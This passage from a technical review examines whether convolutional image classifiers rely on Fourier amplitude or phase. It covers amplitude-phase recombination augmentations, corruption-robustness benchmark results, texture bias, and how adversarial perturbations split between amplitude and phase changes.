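The 2023 study by Tan and colleagues measured how much a convolutional network can learn from amplitude and from phase. They trained ResNet-50 networks on altered CIFAR-10 images, then tested them on ordinary images, images with common corruptions, and images attacked with 20 steps of PGD under the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. For the recombined images, they took each amplitude from an image chosen at random from the same training batch.

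| Training images | Label | Clean | Corrupted | PGD | Share of clean accuracy lost to corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Own class | 94.1% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Phase-only | Own class | 87.2% | 81.5% | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| Recombined | Phase donor | 92.7% | 86.5% | 0.2% | 6.7% |
| Recombined | Amplitude donor | 51.7% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Recombined | Both donors | 92.3% | 84.9% | 1.5% | 8.0% |

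The last column is calculated from the others. The phase-only network lost only about seven points on clean images, although its training images had no natural amplitude spectra and looked very different from clean ones. The network trained to predict the phase donors' classes came within 1.4 points of normal training, even though the amplitudes in its training images carried no information about the correct class.

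A convolutional network can therefore learn to classify CIFAR-10 almost entirely from phase. An ordinary one must also make considerable use of phase, unless it gets far more information from amplitude than the network that scored 51.7%. But a network that needs phase for most of its correct answers could still follow amplitude when the two conflict. For example, it could classify an unfamiliar, cloudy picture with a bird's phase and a frog's amplitude as a frog.

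The share of accuracy each network lost to corruption gives Chen and colleagues some support. The network that learned from amplitude lost 12% of its accuracy, nearly twice as much as the two that learned from phase alone, and the normal network was in between. One would expect this order if amplitude is the more fragile cue and ordinary networks use some of it. But the differences are small, and each comes from a single reported score.

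Tan and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the network trained with both donors' labels. They argued that it could have learned from either component and had still found the features that generalise, which they believed to be mostly in the phase. But a network trained with two labels per image can keep its training error low only by giving weight to both classes, so it could not rely on just one component. In an ordinary test image, amplitude and phase belong to the same class, so the 92.3% result does not show which of them the network used.

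### Why amplitude alone reaches 51.7%

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 is right 10% of the time, so the network trained on the amplitude donors' labels learned a good deal. The donors were paired at random, so the phase donor belonged to the amplitude donor's class only about one time in ten. The network must therefore have learned almost entirely from the amplitudes, which were also intact in the ordinary test images.

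Amplitude again included average colour, which can hint at the class because many photographs of ships and aeroplanes contain a lot of blue. It also reflects overall contrast, the balance of fine and coarse detail, and the main direction of the striped patterns that make up the image, which can suggest a horizon. None of these identifies an object reliably, but together they can make some of the ten classes much more likely than others.

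A convolutional network can measure such things without computing a Fourier transform. Let $z$ be the output of one of its filters across the image, and let $H(u,v)$ be the filter's own transform. If the filter wraps around at the edges, then

$$\sum_{h,w}z(h,w)^2=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u,v}|H(u,v)|^2A(u,v)^2$$

If a network squared each filter's output and averaged the result over the image, the phases would cancel, as they do in the autocorrelation, and the network would measure amplitude in the band of frequencies the filter passes. Real networks usually set negative outputs to zero instead of squaring, so they measure this only approximately. But many average over positions before the final classification, so amplitude is an easy cue for them to pick up.

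The 51.7% probably underestimates how useful amplitude can be. The network learned from recombined images, with their cloudy patterns and misplaced contrast, but was tested on clean photographs with sharp edges. Tan and colleagues did not report how accurately it identified the amplitude donor in new recombined images, which would be a fairer measure.

### Amplitude and texture

Chen and colleagues presented their theory as an explanation for texture bias, a better-known claim about convolutional networks. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures, each with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Ten people and four networks sorted them into 16 categories. The researchers told the people to click on whatever they saw and said there was no right answer.

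Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks mostly chose the texture:

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages leave out the answers that matched neither, which were a substantial share for people and networks alike.

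Shape is only partly related to phase, and texture to amplitude, though the 2023 paper by Tan and colleagues equates them. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same at every position. Amplitude captures the simplest of those statistics, the correlations between pairs of pixels, and some textures have little structure beyond these correlations. *Micro-Texture Synthesis by Phase Randomization* (Galerne, Gousseau and Morel, 2011) describes an algorithm that makes new samples of such "micro-textures" by scrambling a sample's phases.

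Other textures need phase. Raad, Davy and colleagues (2017) report in *A survey of exemplar-based texture synthesis* that the same algorithm fails on "macro-textures", which have more visible structure. For example, it would not reproduce the individual bricks in a brick wall. The vision scientist Béla Julesz proposed that people cannot tell textures apart at a glance if their pairwise statistics match, which would make phase irrelevant. According to Raad and colleagues, researchers then found textures that look different even though the statistics of both pairs and triplets of pixels match. Julesz then proposed that people also respond to small local features such as bars and corners. The network that Ricci and colleagues trained to tell cotton from lace eventually used phase as well as amplitude.

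The method that Geirhos and colleagues used to make their pictures transfers both kinds of texture. Called style transfer, it adjusts an image until its Gram matrices match those of the texture. A Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of a network's filters respond together, summed over all positions. For two filters applied directly to a greyscale image, with outputs $z_1$ and $z_2$, the entry is

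$$\sum_{h,w}z_1z_2=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u,v}H_1\,\overline{H_2}\,A^2$$

where the bar marks the complex conjugate. This again depends only on amplitude. In later layers, after the network has set negative values to zero, the entries also depend on how the image's phases line up. Style transfer can therefore give the cat recognisable wrinkles, whereas an amplitude swap would give it a haze with the same pairwise statistics as elephant skin. A network that preferred texture in the first picture might not prefer amplitude in the second.

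The amplitude spectrum of a picture also depends on things other than texture, such as an object's outline, the horizon and the average colour. A black silhouette on a white background has no texture inside it but still has an amplitude spectrum.

Another result from the texture study fits badly with a simple pairing of shape with phase. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, in which every photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicts the class. The network's share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%. It also tolerated phase noise better than the ordinary ResNet-50, although its greater dependence on shape should have made it more vulnerable to phase noise if shape were simply phase. However, it tolerated most other distortions better too, so a general gain in robustness may have hidden an increased dependence on phase.

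Texture bias is now in dispute. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that a network may follow one cue over another in a conflict test because that cue is more prominent, without needing it to recognise ordinary pictures. They replaced the conflict test with tests that remove cues, and ran these on 20 people and a range of networks. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut pictures into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6×6 grid, which breaks up local shapes as well as the overall outline. People kept 76% with the 6×6 grid. Better training raised the ResNet-50's score on that grid to 62%, so its weakness did not come from the architecture alone.

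Burgert and colleagues also point out that the conflict pictures had texture all over the background, so a network had many more places to find the texture's class than the shape's. Amplitude swaps have a similar problem. The borrowed amplitudes affect the whole picture, so a revolver photographed on a plain background may, after the swap, be surrounded by patterns that match the strength and direction of those in the jigsaw picture.

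## 2020 to 2024: training on recombined images, and the gains against corruptions

Training can discourage networks from using amplitude, usually by changing the amplitudes of the training images while keeping their phases and labels. Researchers first used this method to help networks cope with a change of domain, such as when a network learns from video-game graphics and is then used on photographs.

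### Amplitude swaps between domains

Yang and Soatto (2020), in *FDA*, worked on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. People label street photographs slowly, whereas a video game can supply labelled scenes in bulk, but networks that learn from game scenes do poorly on photographs. Yang and Soatto gave each game scene $s$ the low-frequency amplitudes of a randomly chosen photograph $t$:

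$$x^{s\to t}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\Big(\big[M_\beta A_t+(1-M_\beta)A_s\big]\,e^{iP_s}\Big)$$

The mask $M_\beta$ is 1 where the vertical frequency is within $\beta$ times the image's height of zero and the horizontal frequency is within $\beta$ times its width, and 0 elsewhere. The method needs photographs from the new domain but no labels for them.

Yang and Soatto trained on 24,966 game scenes and tested on photographs of real streets. They measured mean intersection over union, which is the area shared by the prediction and the correct answer divided by the total area the two cover, averaged over 19 classes. The swap alone scored 44.6%, against 42.7% for CyCADA, a more complicated method that trains an extra network to translate the images. A network trained on labelled photographs scored 65.1%. Yang and Soatto's full system, which also averaged three networks and trained them on their own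 confident predictions, scored 50.5%.

The size of the mask had little effect on the score. With an extra loss term that favoured confident predictions on the photographs, $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.09 gave scores of 44.6%, 44.6% and 45.0%. The mask covers about $4\beta^2$ of the spectrum, so the smallest one changed 0.04% of the amplitudes and the largest 3.2%. Most of the swap's benefit must therefore come from the lowest frequencies, which carry average colour and broad differences in lighting.

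Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization*, took on a harder problem, in which the network sees no images from the new domain during training. They mixed the amplitudes of two training images $x$ and $x'$ and kept the phase and label of the first:

$$\hat{A}=(1-\lambda)A_x+\lambda A_{x'},\qquad \hat{x}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\hat{A}\,e^{iP_x}\big)$$

They drew $\lambda$ at random between 0 and a maximum $\eta$. (Their printed formula has a minus sign in the exponent, which would rotate the picture by 180° if coded literally.)

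One of their tests used PACS, a collection of 9,991 photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. A ResNet-18 learned from three of the styles and took its test on the fourth. The table shows its accuracy for each test style:

| Training | Painting | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.6% | 76.8% | 95.9% | 69.5% | 79.9% |
| Low-frequency amplitude swap | 82.0% | 76.2% | 93.9% | 77.3% | 82.3% |
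| Full amplitude swap | 83.5% | 76.1% | 94.5% | 77.1% | 82.8% |
| Amplitude mixing | 83.9% | 77.0% | 95.6% | 77.4% | 83.4% |
| Consistency penalty only | 82.7% | 78.1% | 95.4% | 74.8% | 82.7% |
| Mixing and consistency penalty | 85.4% | 78.4% | 95.2% | 79.2% | 84.5% |

Mixing helped a lot with paintings and sketches but hardly at all with cartoons and photographs. Xu and colleagues thought a full swap might be too drastic for the network to learn from. The consistency penalty penalizes differences between the network's predictions and those of a "teacher", a running average of the network's earlier versions. With the amplitudes unchanged, this penalty alone gave most of the improvement that mixing did.

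Xu and colleagues also offered a mathematical reason why varying amplitude should shift a network towards phase. Let $h$ be the features the network extracts from an altered image, $\bar{h}$ their average over all alterations, and $W$ the weights of the final layer. The expected loss is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(W^{\top}h,y)\big]\approx\ell(W^{\top}\bar{h},y)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^{\top}H\Delta\big],\qquad \Delta=W^{\top}(\bar{h}-h)$$

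where $H$ is the curvature of the loss. The last term is never negative, and it grows when the final layer puts weight on features that vary between alterations. Training therefore reduces the weight on features that depend on amplitude and leaves the features that depend on phase.

The argument assumes that features divide neatly into these two kinds. It also applies to any random alteration. A network trained on randomly rotated images, for example, learns to give less weight to features that change with rotation.

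### Amplitude-phase recombination

Chen and colleagues developed APR in the same year to reduce networks' reliance on amplitude, with common corruptions as the main target. Their method has two forms. APR-P, for pairs, takes the amplitudes from another training image:

$$\mathrm{APR\text{-}P}(x_i,x_j)=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(A_{x_j}e^{iP_{x_i}}\big),\quad\text{with label }y_i$$

APR-S, for single images, makes two altered versions of one image, $S(x_i)$ and $\tilde{S}(x_i)$, and combines the phase of the first with the amplitudes of the second:

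$$\mathrm{APR\text{-}S}(x_i)=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(A_{\tilde{S}(x_i)}e^{iP_{S(x_i)}}\big),\quad\text{with label }y_i$$

APR-SP uses both. Training on a batch of images goes as follows:

1. For APR-S, apply two different random sets of operations, such as rotating, shearing or reducing the number of brightness levels, to an image. Recombine the two results.
2. For APR-P, shuffle a copy of the batch so that each image gets a random partner, and give each image its partner's amplitudes.
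3. Keep the label of the image that supplied the phase.
4. Update the network with the ordinary classification loss.

The operations in the first step come from AugMix, an augmentation method from 2019. AugMix sends an image through three random chains of operations, averages the three results with random weights, and blends the average with the original. It also penalises the network for giving different predictions for different versions of the same image. Chen and colleagues left out operations that overlap with the test corruptions, such as changes of contrast and brightness.

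### Results on corrupted images

On the CIFAR sets, Chen and colleagues averaged the error over four convolutional architectures. CIFAR-100-C is the corrupted version of CIFAR-100.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.0% | 55.6% |
| Adversarial training | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| Mixup (blends two images and their labels) | 23.5% | 52.6% |
| APR-P | 19.7% | 46.6% |
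| AugMix | 12.5% | 38.3% |
| APR-S | 12.2% | 36.8% |
| APR-SP | 10.0% | 33.9% |

APR-SP cut the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by about two thirds. It also reduced the error on clean images from 5.4% to 4.7%, whereas adversarial training raised it to 17.3%.

On ImageNet-C, APR-SP lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6 to 65.0, while its error on clean images rose slightly, from 23.9% to 24.4%. The mean corruption error was 69.3 with APR-P alone and 70.5 with APR-S alone, both a little worse than AugMix at 68.4. Chen and colleagues also combined APR-SP with DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through image-processing networks with randomly altered weights. The combination lowered the mean corruption error to 57.5, from 63.1 with DeepAugment alone.

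The gains varied widely between corruptions. In this table, 100 is AlexNet's error on the same corruption:

| Corruption | Standard | APR-SP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 82 | 54 | −28 |
| Fog | 75 | 49 | −26 |
| Gaussian noise | 79 | 55 | −24 |
| Snow | 86 | 62 | −24 |
| Low contrast | 79 | 57 | −22 |
| Shot noise | 80 | 61 | −19 |
| Frost | 81 | 62 | −19 |
| Motion blur | 84 | 68 | −16 |
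| Defocus blur | 82 | 68 | −14 |
| Brightness | 65 | 53 | −12 |
| JPEG compression | 80 | 69 | −11 |
| Elastic distortion | 91 | 83 | −8 |
| Pixelation | 77 | 70 | −7 |
| Glass blur | 90 | 84 | −6 |
| Zoom blur | 80 | 80 | 0 |

If APR works by making networks ignore amplitude, it should help most with corruptions that change amplitude and leave phase alone. Some of the results fit this prediction. Lowering the contrast shrinks the amplitudes by a common factor without changing phase, and APR-SP helps a lot with this corruption. Glass blur swaps nearby pixels and elastic distortion stretches small regions, so both move edges and damage phase. APR-SP helps little with either.

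The results for noise and defocus blur don't fit this pattern. Noise shifts phases as well as amplitudes, yet the gains against it are among the largest. Defocus blur is symmetrical, so it can only leave a phase unchanged or flip it by 180°, and it mostly leaves the strong, low-frequency waves unchanged, yet the gain against it is slightly below average.

The gains on noise may have a simpler cause, which is that learning to recognise objects through the cloudy clutter of recombined images gives a network some practice with noise and fog. AugMix suggests a similar effect. It lowered the error on zoom blur from 80 to 66, probably because an average of several shifted and sheared copies of an image looks rather like zoom blur.

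Chen and colleagues also added waves of different frequencies to CIFAR-10 test images, one at a time. The standard network misclassified more than 80% of the images when the wave had a high frequency. APR-P reduced errors most at low and intermediate frequencies, and APR-S at high ones, which may be why the two work better together than separately.

### Smaller gains in later papers

Two later papers report higher ImageNet-C errors for APR-SP than the 2021 paper does. *HybridAugment++* (Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu, 2023) reports 68.9, and *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap* (Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio, 2024) reports 72.7. The standard ResNet-50 in the 2024 paper also performs better than the one in the 2021 paper.

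| Reported by | Standard | AugMix | APR-SP | Gain from APR-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 80.6 | 68.4 | 65.0 | 15.6 |
| Yucel and colleagues | 80.6 | 68.4 | 68.9 | 11.7 |
| Vaish and colleagues | 76.7 | 72.0 | 72.7 | 4.0 |

AugMix is slightly ahead of APR-SP in both later papers. Differences in training may explain part of the disagreement. For instance, Vaish and colleagues trained for 90 epochs (passes through the training images) and Chen and colleagues for 100, though that difference is small. The size of APR-SP's advantage on ImageNet remains uncertain.

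Vaish and colleagues also found that the benefit did not extend to every test set. On ImageNet-3DCC, whose corruptions account for a scene's depth and geometry, APR-SP raised the mean corruption error from 76.1 to 78.4. It also lowered accuracy on ImageNet-v2, a newly collected set of ordinary test photographs, from 70.8% to 67.2%.

### Recognising unfamiliar classes

APR also helps networks be less confident about images from classes they have never seen. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a network is more confident about a random image from a familiar class than about one from an unfamiliar class, so guessing scores 50%.

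Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested how well it could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from those in six other image sets. Its average AUROC was 88.1% with standard training, 93.1% with APR-P and 94.7% with APR-SP. CSI, a method designed for this task, scored 94.0%. On a harder test with ImageNet, the standard network scored 40.9% because it tended to be more confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones. APR-SP raised the score to 62.3%.

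### HybridAugment and HybridAugment++

The 2023 paper by Yucel and colleagues tested a different kind of recombination, which mixes frequency bands without separating amplitude from phase. Their basic method, HybridAugment, adds one image's fine detail to a blurred copy of another:

$$\mathrm{HA}(x_i,x_j)=L(x_i)+\big[x_j-L(x_j)\big],\quad\text{with label }y_i$$

Here $L$ is a Gaussian blur, and subtracting the blurred copy from an image leaves its fine detail. HybridAugment++ also replaces the amplitudes of the blurred image with those of a third image, $x_z$:

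$$\mathrm{HA^{++}}(x_i,x_j,x_z)=\mathrm{APR\text{-}P}\big(L(x_i),x_z\big)+\big[x_j-L(x_j)\big]$$

Both methods have single-image versions as well, which recombine altered copies of one picture as APR-S does.

HybridAugment's blur is very mild, so it mostly blends fine detail from two images instead of fully swapping it. The blur covers 3×3 pixels with a standard deviation of half a pixel, so its three weights in each direction are about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. For the finest vertical stripes, whose pixels alternate between light and dark, it multiplies the amplitude by $0.79-0.21$, or about 0.57. The image that supplies the label therefore keeps 57% of its amplitude there, and the other image contributes 43% of its own.

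Yucel and colleagues compared the methods on five architectures. Standard training gave an average error of 28.3% on CIFAR-10-C and 54.7% on CIFAR-100-C.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, pairs only | CIFAR-10-C, pairs and single images | CIFAR-100-C, pairs and single images |
|---|---|---|---|
| APR | 19.1% | 9.8% | 33.4% |
| HybridAugment | 18.3% | 10.4% | 34.0% |
| HybridAugment++ | 14.5% | 8.9% | 31.5% |

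With augmentation applied to both image pairs and single images, HybridAugment scored 71.2 on ImageNet-C and HybridAugment++ scored 67.3, compared with the 68.9 the paper reports for APR-SP. When DeepAugment was added, HybridAugment++ and APR-SP scored almost the same, at 58.9 and 59.1.

A stronger blur improved HybridAugment++'s ImageNet-C score to 65.8 but raised its clean error from 23.7% to 25.5%. It also worsened its results on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$, a second collection of corruptions. Yucel and colleagues suggested that the two collections affect different frequencies. If so, the best blur depends on the benchmark, and some of the improvement on ImageNet-C comes from choosing a blur that suits its particular corruptions.

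The method also lowered the mean corruption error of Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer, from 59.5 to 54.8, but the model's accuracy on clean images dropped from 81.2% to 80.6%.

### Adding single waves

A rival approach leaves the image's own spectrum almost untouched and adds one wave of random frequency and direction. Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, used waves of the form

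$$U(h,w)=R\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(uh+vw)}{N}-\phi\right)$$

where $R$ sets the strength and $\phi$ the phase. Adding $U$ to an image changes the coefficient at $(u,v)$ and its mirror partner, and no others unless pixels have to be clipped. Both the amplitude and the phase of that one wave can change. The strongest waves in training raised and lowered the brightness of a CIFAR image by about 23 of the 255 steps.

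Soklaski and colleagues added this operation to AugMix's list. For a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with broad layers, the error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 10.9% to 9.9%. The main exceptions were impulse noise and low contrast. The gain against the waves themselves was much larger. When the researchers added the single most damaging wave of the same maximum strength to every test image, the error was 88% with standard training, 83% with AugMix and 15% with AugMix plus waves.

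Vaish and colleagues later made the waves the centre of a method called Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation (AFA). It adds a different wave to each colour channel $c$,

$$x_c^{a}=\mathrm{clip}\big(x_c+\sigma_c W_c\big)$$

where $W_c$ is a wave with a random frequency and direction, and $\sigma_c$ is a random strength, usually small but occasionally large. The network trains on both the altered images and ordinary ones. In convolutional networks, the two kinds pass through separate normalisation layers, which rescale signals according to their average and spread. Testing uses only the layers for ordinary images.

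Adding waves without the separate layers lowered a ResNet-18's score on ImageNet-C only slightly, from 84.7 to 84.4, but adding them with the layers lowered it to 81.0. For a ResNet-50, the full method lowered the score from 76.7 to 68.0, compared with the 72.7 that the same paper gives for APR-SP. Combining AFA with APR-SP gave 66.7. AFA roughly doubles the computation of standard training, mainly because the network processes two versions of each batch.

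### How much of the gain comes from phase

Several of these papers tested a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C, with standard errors of 26.9% or 27.0%, so their results are roughly comparable.

| Training | What changes in the images | Error | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| APR-P | Amplitudes come from another image | 18.3% | Chen and colleagues |
| Single waves | One added wave | 18.1% | Soklaski and colleagues |
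| HybridAugment, pairs | Another image supplies some fine detail | 16.4% | Yucel and colleagues |
| Geometric operations | Rotation, shearing and shifts | 15.2% | Soklaski and colleagues |
| AugMix | Geometric operations and changes of tone | 10.9% | Soklaski and colleagues |
| APR-S | AugMix's operations, then recombination | 10.6% | Chen and colleagues |
| APR-SP | APR-S and APR-P together | 9.1% | Chen and colleagues |
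| HybridAugment++ | Amplitudes and fine detail, pairs and single images | 8.3% | Yucel and colleagues |

APR-P tests the idea behind APR most directly, because only phase can predict the label. It removes about a third of the error, but training with single waves does as well and training with geometric operations does better, even though amplitude can still help predict the class in both cases. Soklaski and colleagues' networks were also trained with AugMix's consistency penalty, which probably accounts for some of their gain.

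APR-S lowers the error much further than APR-P, although it leaves amplitude informative because both of its altered versions show the same object. A ship's phases are still paired with a ship's amplitudes. APR-S does only slightly better than AugMix on CIFAR and slightly worse on ImageNet-C, so most of its benefit seems to come from the operations it borrows.

Combining APR-P with APR-S does improve on APR-S alone, as Chen and colleagues could point out. Yucel and colleagues kept APR-S but replaced APR-P with the paired version of HybridAugment, which doesn't separate amplitude from phase. The average error over five architectures changed from 9.8% to 10.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 33.4% to 33.3% on CIFAR-100-C. On corrupted images, then, swapping amplitudes between images worked about as well as mixing in another image's fine detail. Both methods make fine detail a less reliable clue, which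 may explain the similar results.

Still, not every extra operation helps. When Soklaski and colleagues added changes of brightness, colour, contrast and sharpness to AugMix, the error on CIFAR-10-C stayed at 10.9%, even though some of those changes overlap with the test corruptions. HybridAugment++ also does clearly better than HybridAugment, so amplitude swapping can provide a benefit that blending fine detail does not.

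The evidence for amplitude swapping is stronger on images from unfamiliar classes. The paired version of HybridAugment scored 89.0% in the same test where standard training scored 88.1% and APR-P scored 93.1%. APR-P's lead over HybridAugment was largest on house-number photographs, at 98.1% to 84.9%. These results fit Chen and colleagues' view that networks are overconfident about images from unfamiliar classes partly because the amplitudes are familiar.

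The corruption results are weaker evidence about what ordinary networks rely on, because ordinary networks never train on altered amplitudes. Chen and colleagues also did not run a conflict test on APR-trained networks, which would have shown directly how much the training changed their reliance on amplitude and phase.

### Where these methods stand in 2026

Better general training has since matched much of APR's original gain. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that stronger augmentation and optimisation lower a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 66.5. The paper's own method, S&D, lowers the error further, to 61.5. It finds the internal channels whose outputs change least when an image is corrupted, then replaces less stable channels with flipped or rearranged copies of the stable ones.

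Newer architectures make a larger difference. The following ImageNet-C scores come from papers with different training procedures, so small gaps mean little. PRIME is an augmentation method that randomly changes the shape, colour and frequency content of images, and CCT is a compact transformer with some convolutional layers.

| Network | Training | Mean corruption error | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
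| ResNet-50 | APR-SP | 65.0 | Chen and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | Modern training and S&D | 61.5 | Yang and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | PRIME and AFA | 59.2 | Vaish and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | DeepAugment and APR-SP | 57.5 | Chen and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | DeepAugment, AugMix and HybridAugment++ | 56.1 | Yucel and colleagues |
| Swin-Tiny | HybridAugment++ | 54.8 | Yucel and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Modern training | 53.6 | Yang and colleagues |
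| CCT | PRIME and AFA | 52.8 | Vaish and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Modern training and S&D | 50.7 | Yang and colleagues |

ConvNeXt-Base, a 2022 convolutional network trained with modern methods but no amplitude swapping, does better than any ResNet-50 in the table. Its size and accuracy help, since a network that makes fewer errors on clean images usually makes fewer on corrupted ones too. The two best ResNet-50 scores come from adding recombination to DeepAugment, so amplitude swapping is still useful when combined with other methods.

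Recent work has also varied training images in other ways. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) uses stylised synthetic images. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) reports that injecting Gaussian noise during training lowered average error by 1.6 points for AugMix and by 3.6 points for VIPAug, a method that alters images in the Fourier domain. AugMix still had the lower error.

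## 2022 to 2026: whether adversarial perturbations act through amplitude or phase

In 2021, Chen and colleagues wrote that common perturbations change high-frequency amplitude a lot but have "little influence" on phase, which would explain why an attacked image can fool a network and still look normal to a person. Noise is an exception because it changes both amplitude and phase. Some geometry is enough to check whether the claim holds for adversarial perturbations.

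### What a perturbation does to one wave

Like noise, an adversarial perturbation adds some complex number $D$ to each coefficient $X=Ae^{iP}$. Think of $X$ as an arrow of length $A$, and split $D$ into a part $a$ that points along the arrow and a part $b$ at right angles to it. Then

$$X+D=e^{iP}(A+a+ib)$$

and the new amplitude and the change in phase are

$$A'=\sqrt{(A+a)^2+b^2},\qquad \Delta P=\mathrm{atan2}(b,\,A+a)$$

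If $D$ is much smaller than $A$, the part along the arrow, $a$, changes the amplitude to about $A+a$, and the part at right angles, $b$, changes the phase by about $b/A$ radians.

Suppose a perturbation of size 1 is at right angles to a wave's arrow. If the wave's amplitude is 10, it rises to $\sqrt{101}$, or about 10.05, and the phase shifts by about 5.7°. If the amplitude is 1, it rises to $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, and the phase shifts by 45°. The same perturbation pointing along the arrow would raise the amplitudes to 11 and 2 and leave both phases unchanged.

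A perturbation of size 1 is realistic. If an attacker changes every pixel of a 32×32 image by the full 8/255, the root-mean-square size of $D$ over all frequencies is $32\times 8/255$, or almost exactly 1. An idealised picture of that size, with amplitudes that fall exactly as $1/f$ and pixel values with a standard deviation of 0.25, has an amplitude of about 56 at frequency 1 and 3.5 at frequency 16. A right-angled perturbation of size 1 therefore turns the wave at frequency 1 by 1° and the wave at frequency 16 by 16°.

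The amplitude changes by a fraction $a/A$ and the phase by $b/A$ radians. If the perturbation's direction is unrelated to the image's phases, $a$ and $b$ are equally large on average, so a typical 10% change in amplitude comes with a typical phase change of about 6°. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) derived formulas for Gaussian noise that agree with this in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*. In their formulas, when the noise is weak, the phase change and the fractional amplitude change both have a variance of about $K^2/2$, where $K$ is the size of the noise divided by the wave's amplitude.

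A perturbation leaves an image's phase unchanged only if, at every frequency, its waves line up with the image's waves or directly oppose them. Adversarial attacks don't have to meet this condition, so the 2021 statement holds for some corruptions, such as low contrast, but not in general.

### Changes measured in attacked images

Pei and colleagues also measured the effects of real attacks on 512 ImageNet photographs, using PGD and AutoAttack at several budgets against five networks, one of them a vision transformer. The percentage change in amplitude and the angular change in phase both rose fairly steadily with frequency, as expected from the geometry when a perturbation's strength falls off more slowly than the photograph's.

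They concluded that attacks leave low-frequency amplitudes almost unchanged but disturb phase at every frequency. The phase result may come partly from their method. Their published formula subtracts one angle from the other, so a phase that moves from 359° to 1° counts as a change of 358° instead of 2°. If their code does the same, it overstates the phase changes, including those at low frequencies.

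Their defence suggests that the low frequencies of both the amplitude and phase spectra keep useful information. It adds noise to an attacked image, then removes it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, which is meant to remove the perturbation too. With this process alone, a Wide ResNet was 71.7% accurate under AutoAttack. Accuracy rose to 77.4% when the researchers restored the attacked image's lowest-frequency amplitudes at each step, and to 76.2% when they instead kept the lowest-frequency phases close to the attacked image's.

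Other papers contradict each other about whether attacks mainly damage phase or amplitude. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DAT*, show an example in which they say the attack severely damages phase and rarely affects amplitude. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting* (2025) repeats the older view that noise easily manipulates amplitude. The geometry gives little support to either claim about how much each spectrum changes. But equal changes to amplitude and phase may not harm a network equally, and comparing their effects requires separating the two changes.

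### Two diagnostic images

Tan and colleagues separated them in 2022 by recombining a clean image $x$ with its own attacked version $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$:

$$x_{\mathrm{AA}}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(A_{x_{\mathrm{adv}}}e^{iP_x}\big),\qquad x_{\mathrm{AP}}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(A_x\,e^{iP_{x_{\mathrm{adv}}}}\big)$$

The first is the adversarial amplitude image, with the attack's amplitudes and clean phases. The second is the adversarial phase image, with clean amplitudes and the attack's phases. (One sentence in the paper describes the two constructions the wrong way round. The equations are right, and they match the names.)

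When the perturbation is small compared with the wave, the adversarial amplitude image receives the part along the arrow, the adversarial phase image receives the part at right angles, and the two changes add up to the original perturbation. The two parts separate less cleanly when the wave is weak. In the second worked case, a perturbation entirely at right angles still raised the amplitude by 41%, so some of its effect would appear in the adversarial amplitude image.

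Tan and colleagues showed both kinds of image to three networks with standard training on CIFAR-10. The table gives the error rates:

| Attack | Network | Clean | Full attack | Adversarial amplitude | Adversarial phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ResNet-18 | 5.2% | 34.4% | 22.6% | 27.0% |
| FGSM | Wide ResNet | 6.0% | 33.2% | 21.5% | 26.3% |
| FGSM | DenseNet | 6.6% | 42.7% | 29.6% | 34.8% |
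| PGD | ResNet-18 | 5.2% | 99.9% | 37.8% | 76.4% |
| PGD | Wide ResNet | 6.0% | 99.8% | 36.0% | 76.5% |
| PGD | DenseNet | 6.6% | 100.0% | 50.4% | 87.4% |

Adversarial phases did more harm than adversarial amplitudes in all six rows. The difference was small under FGSM and large under PGD, where adversarial phases alone raised ResNet-18's error to about 75%. Adversarial amplitudes alone still raised the same network's error from 5.2% to 37.8%.

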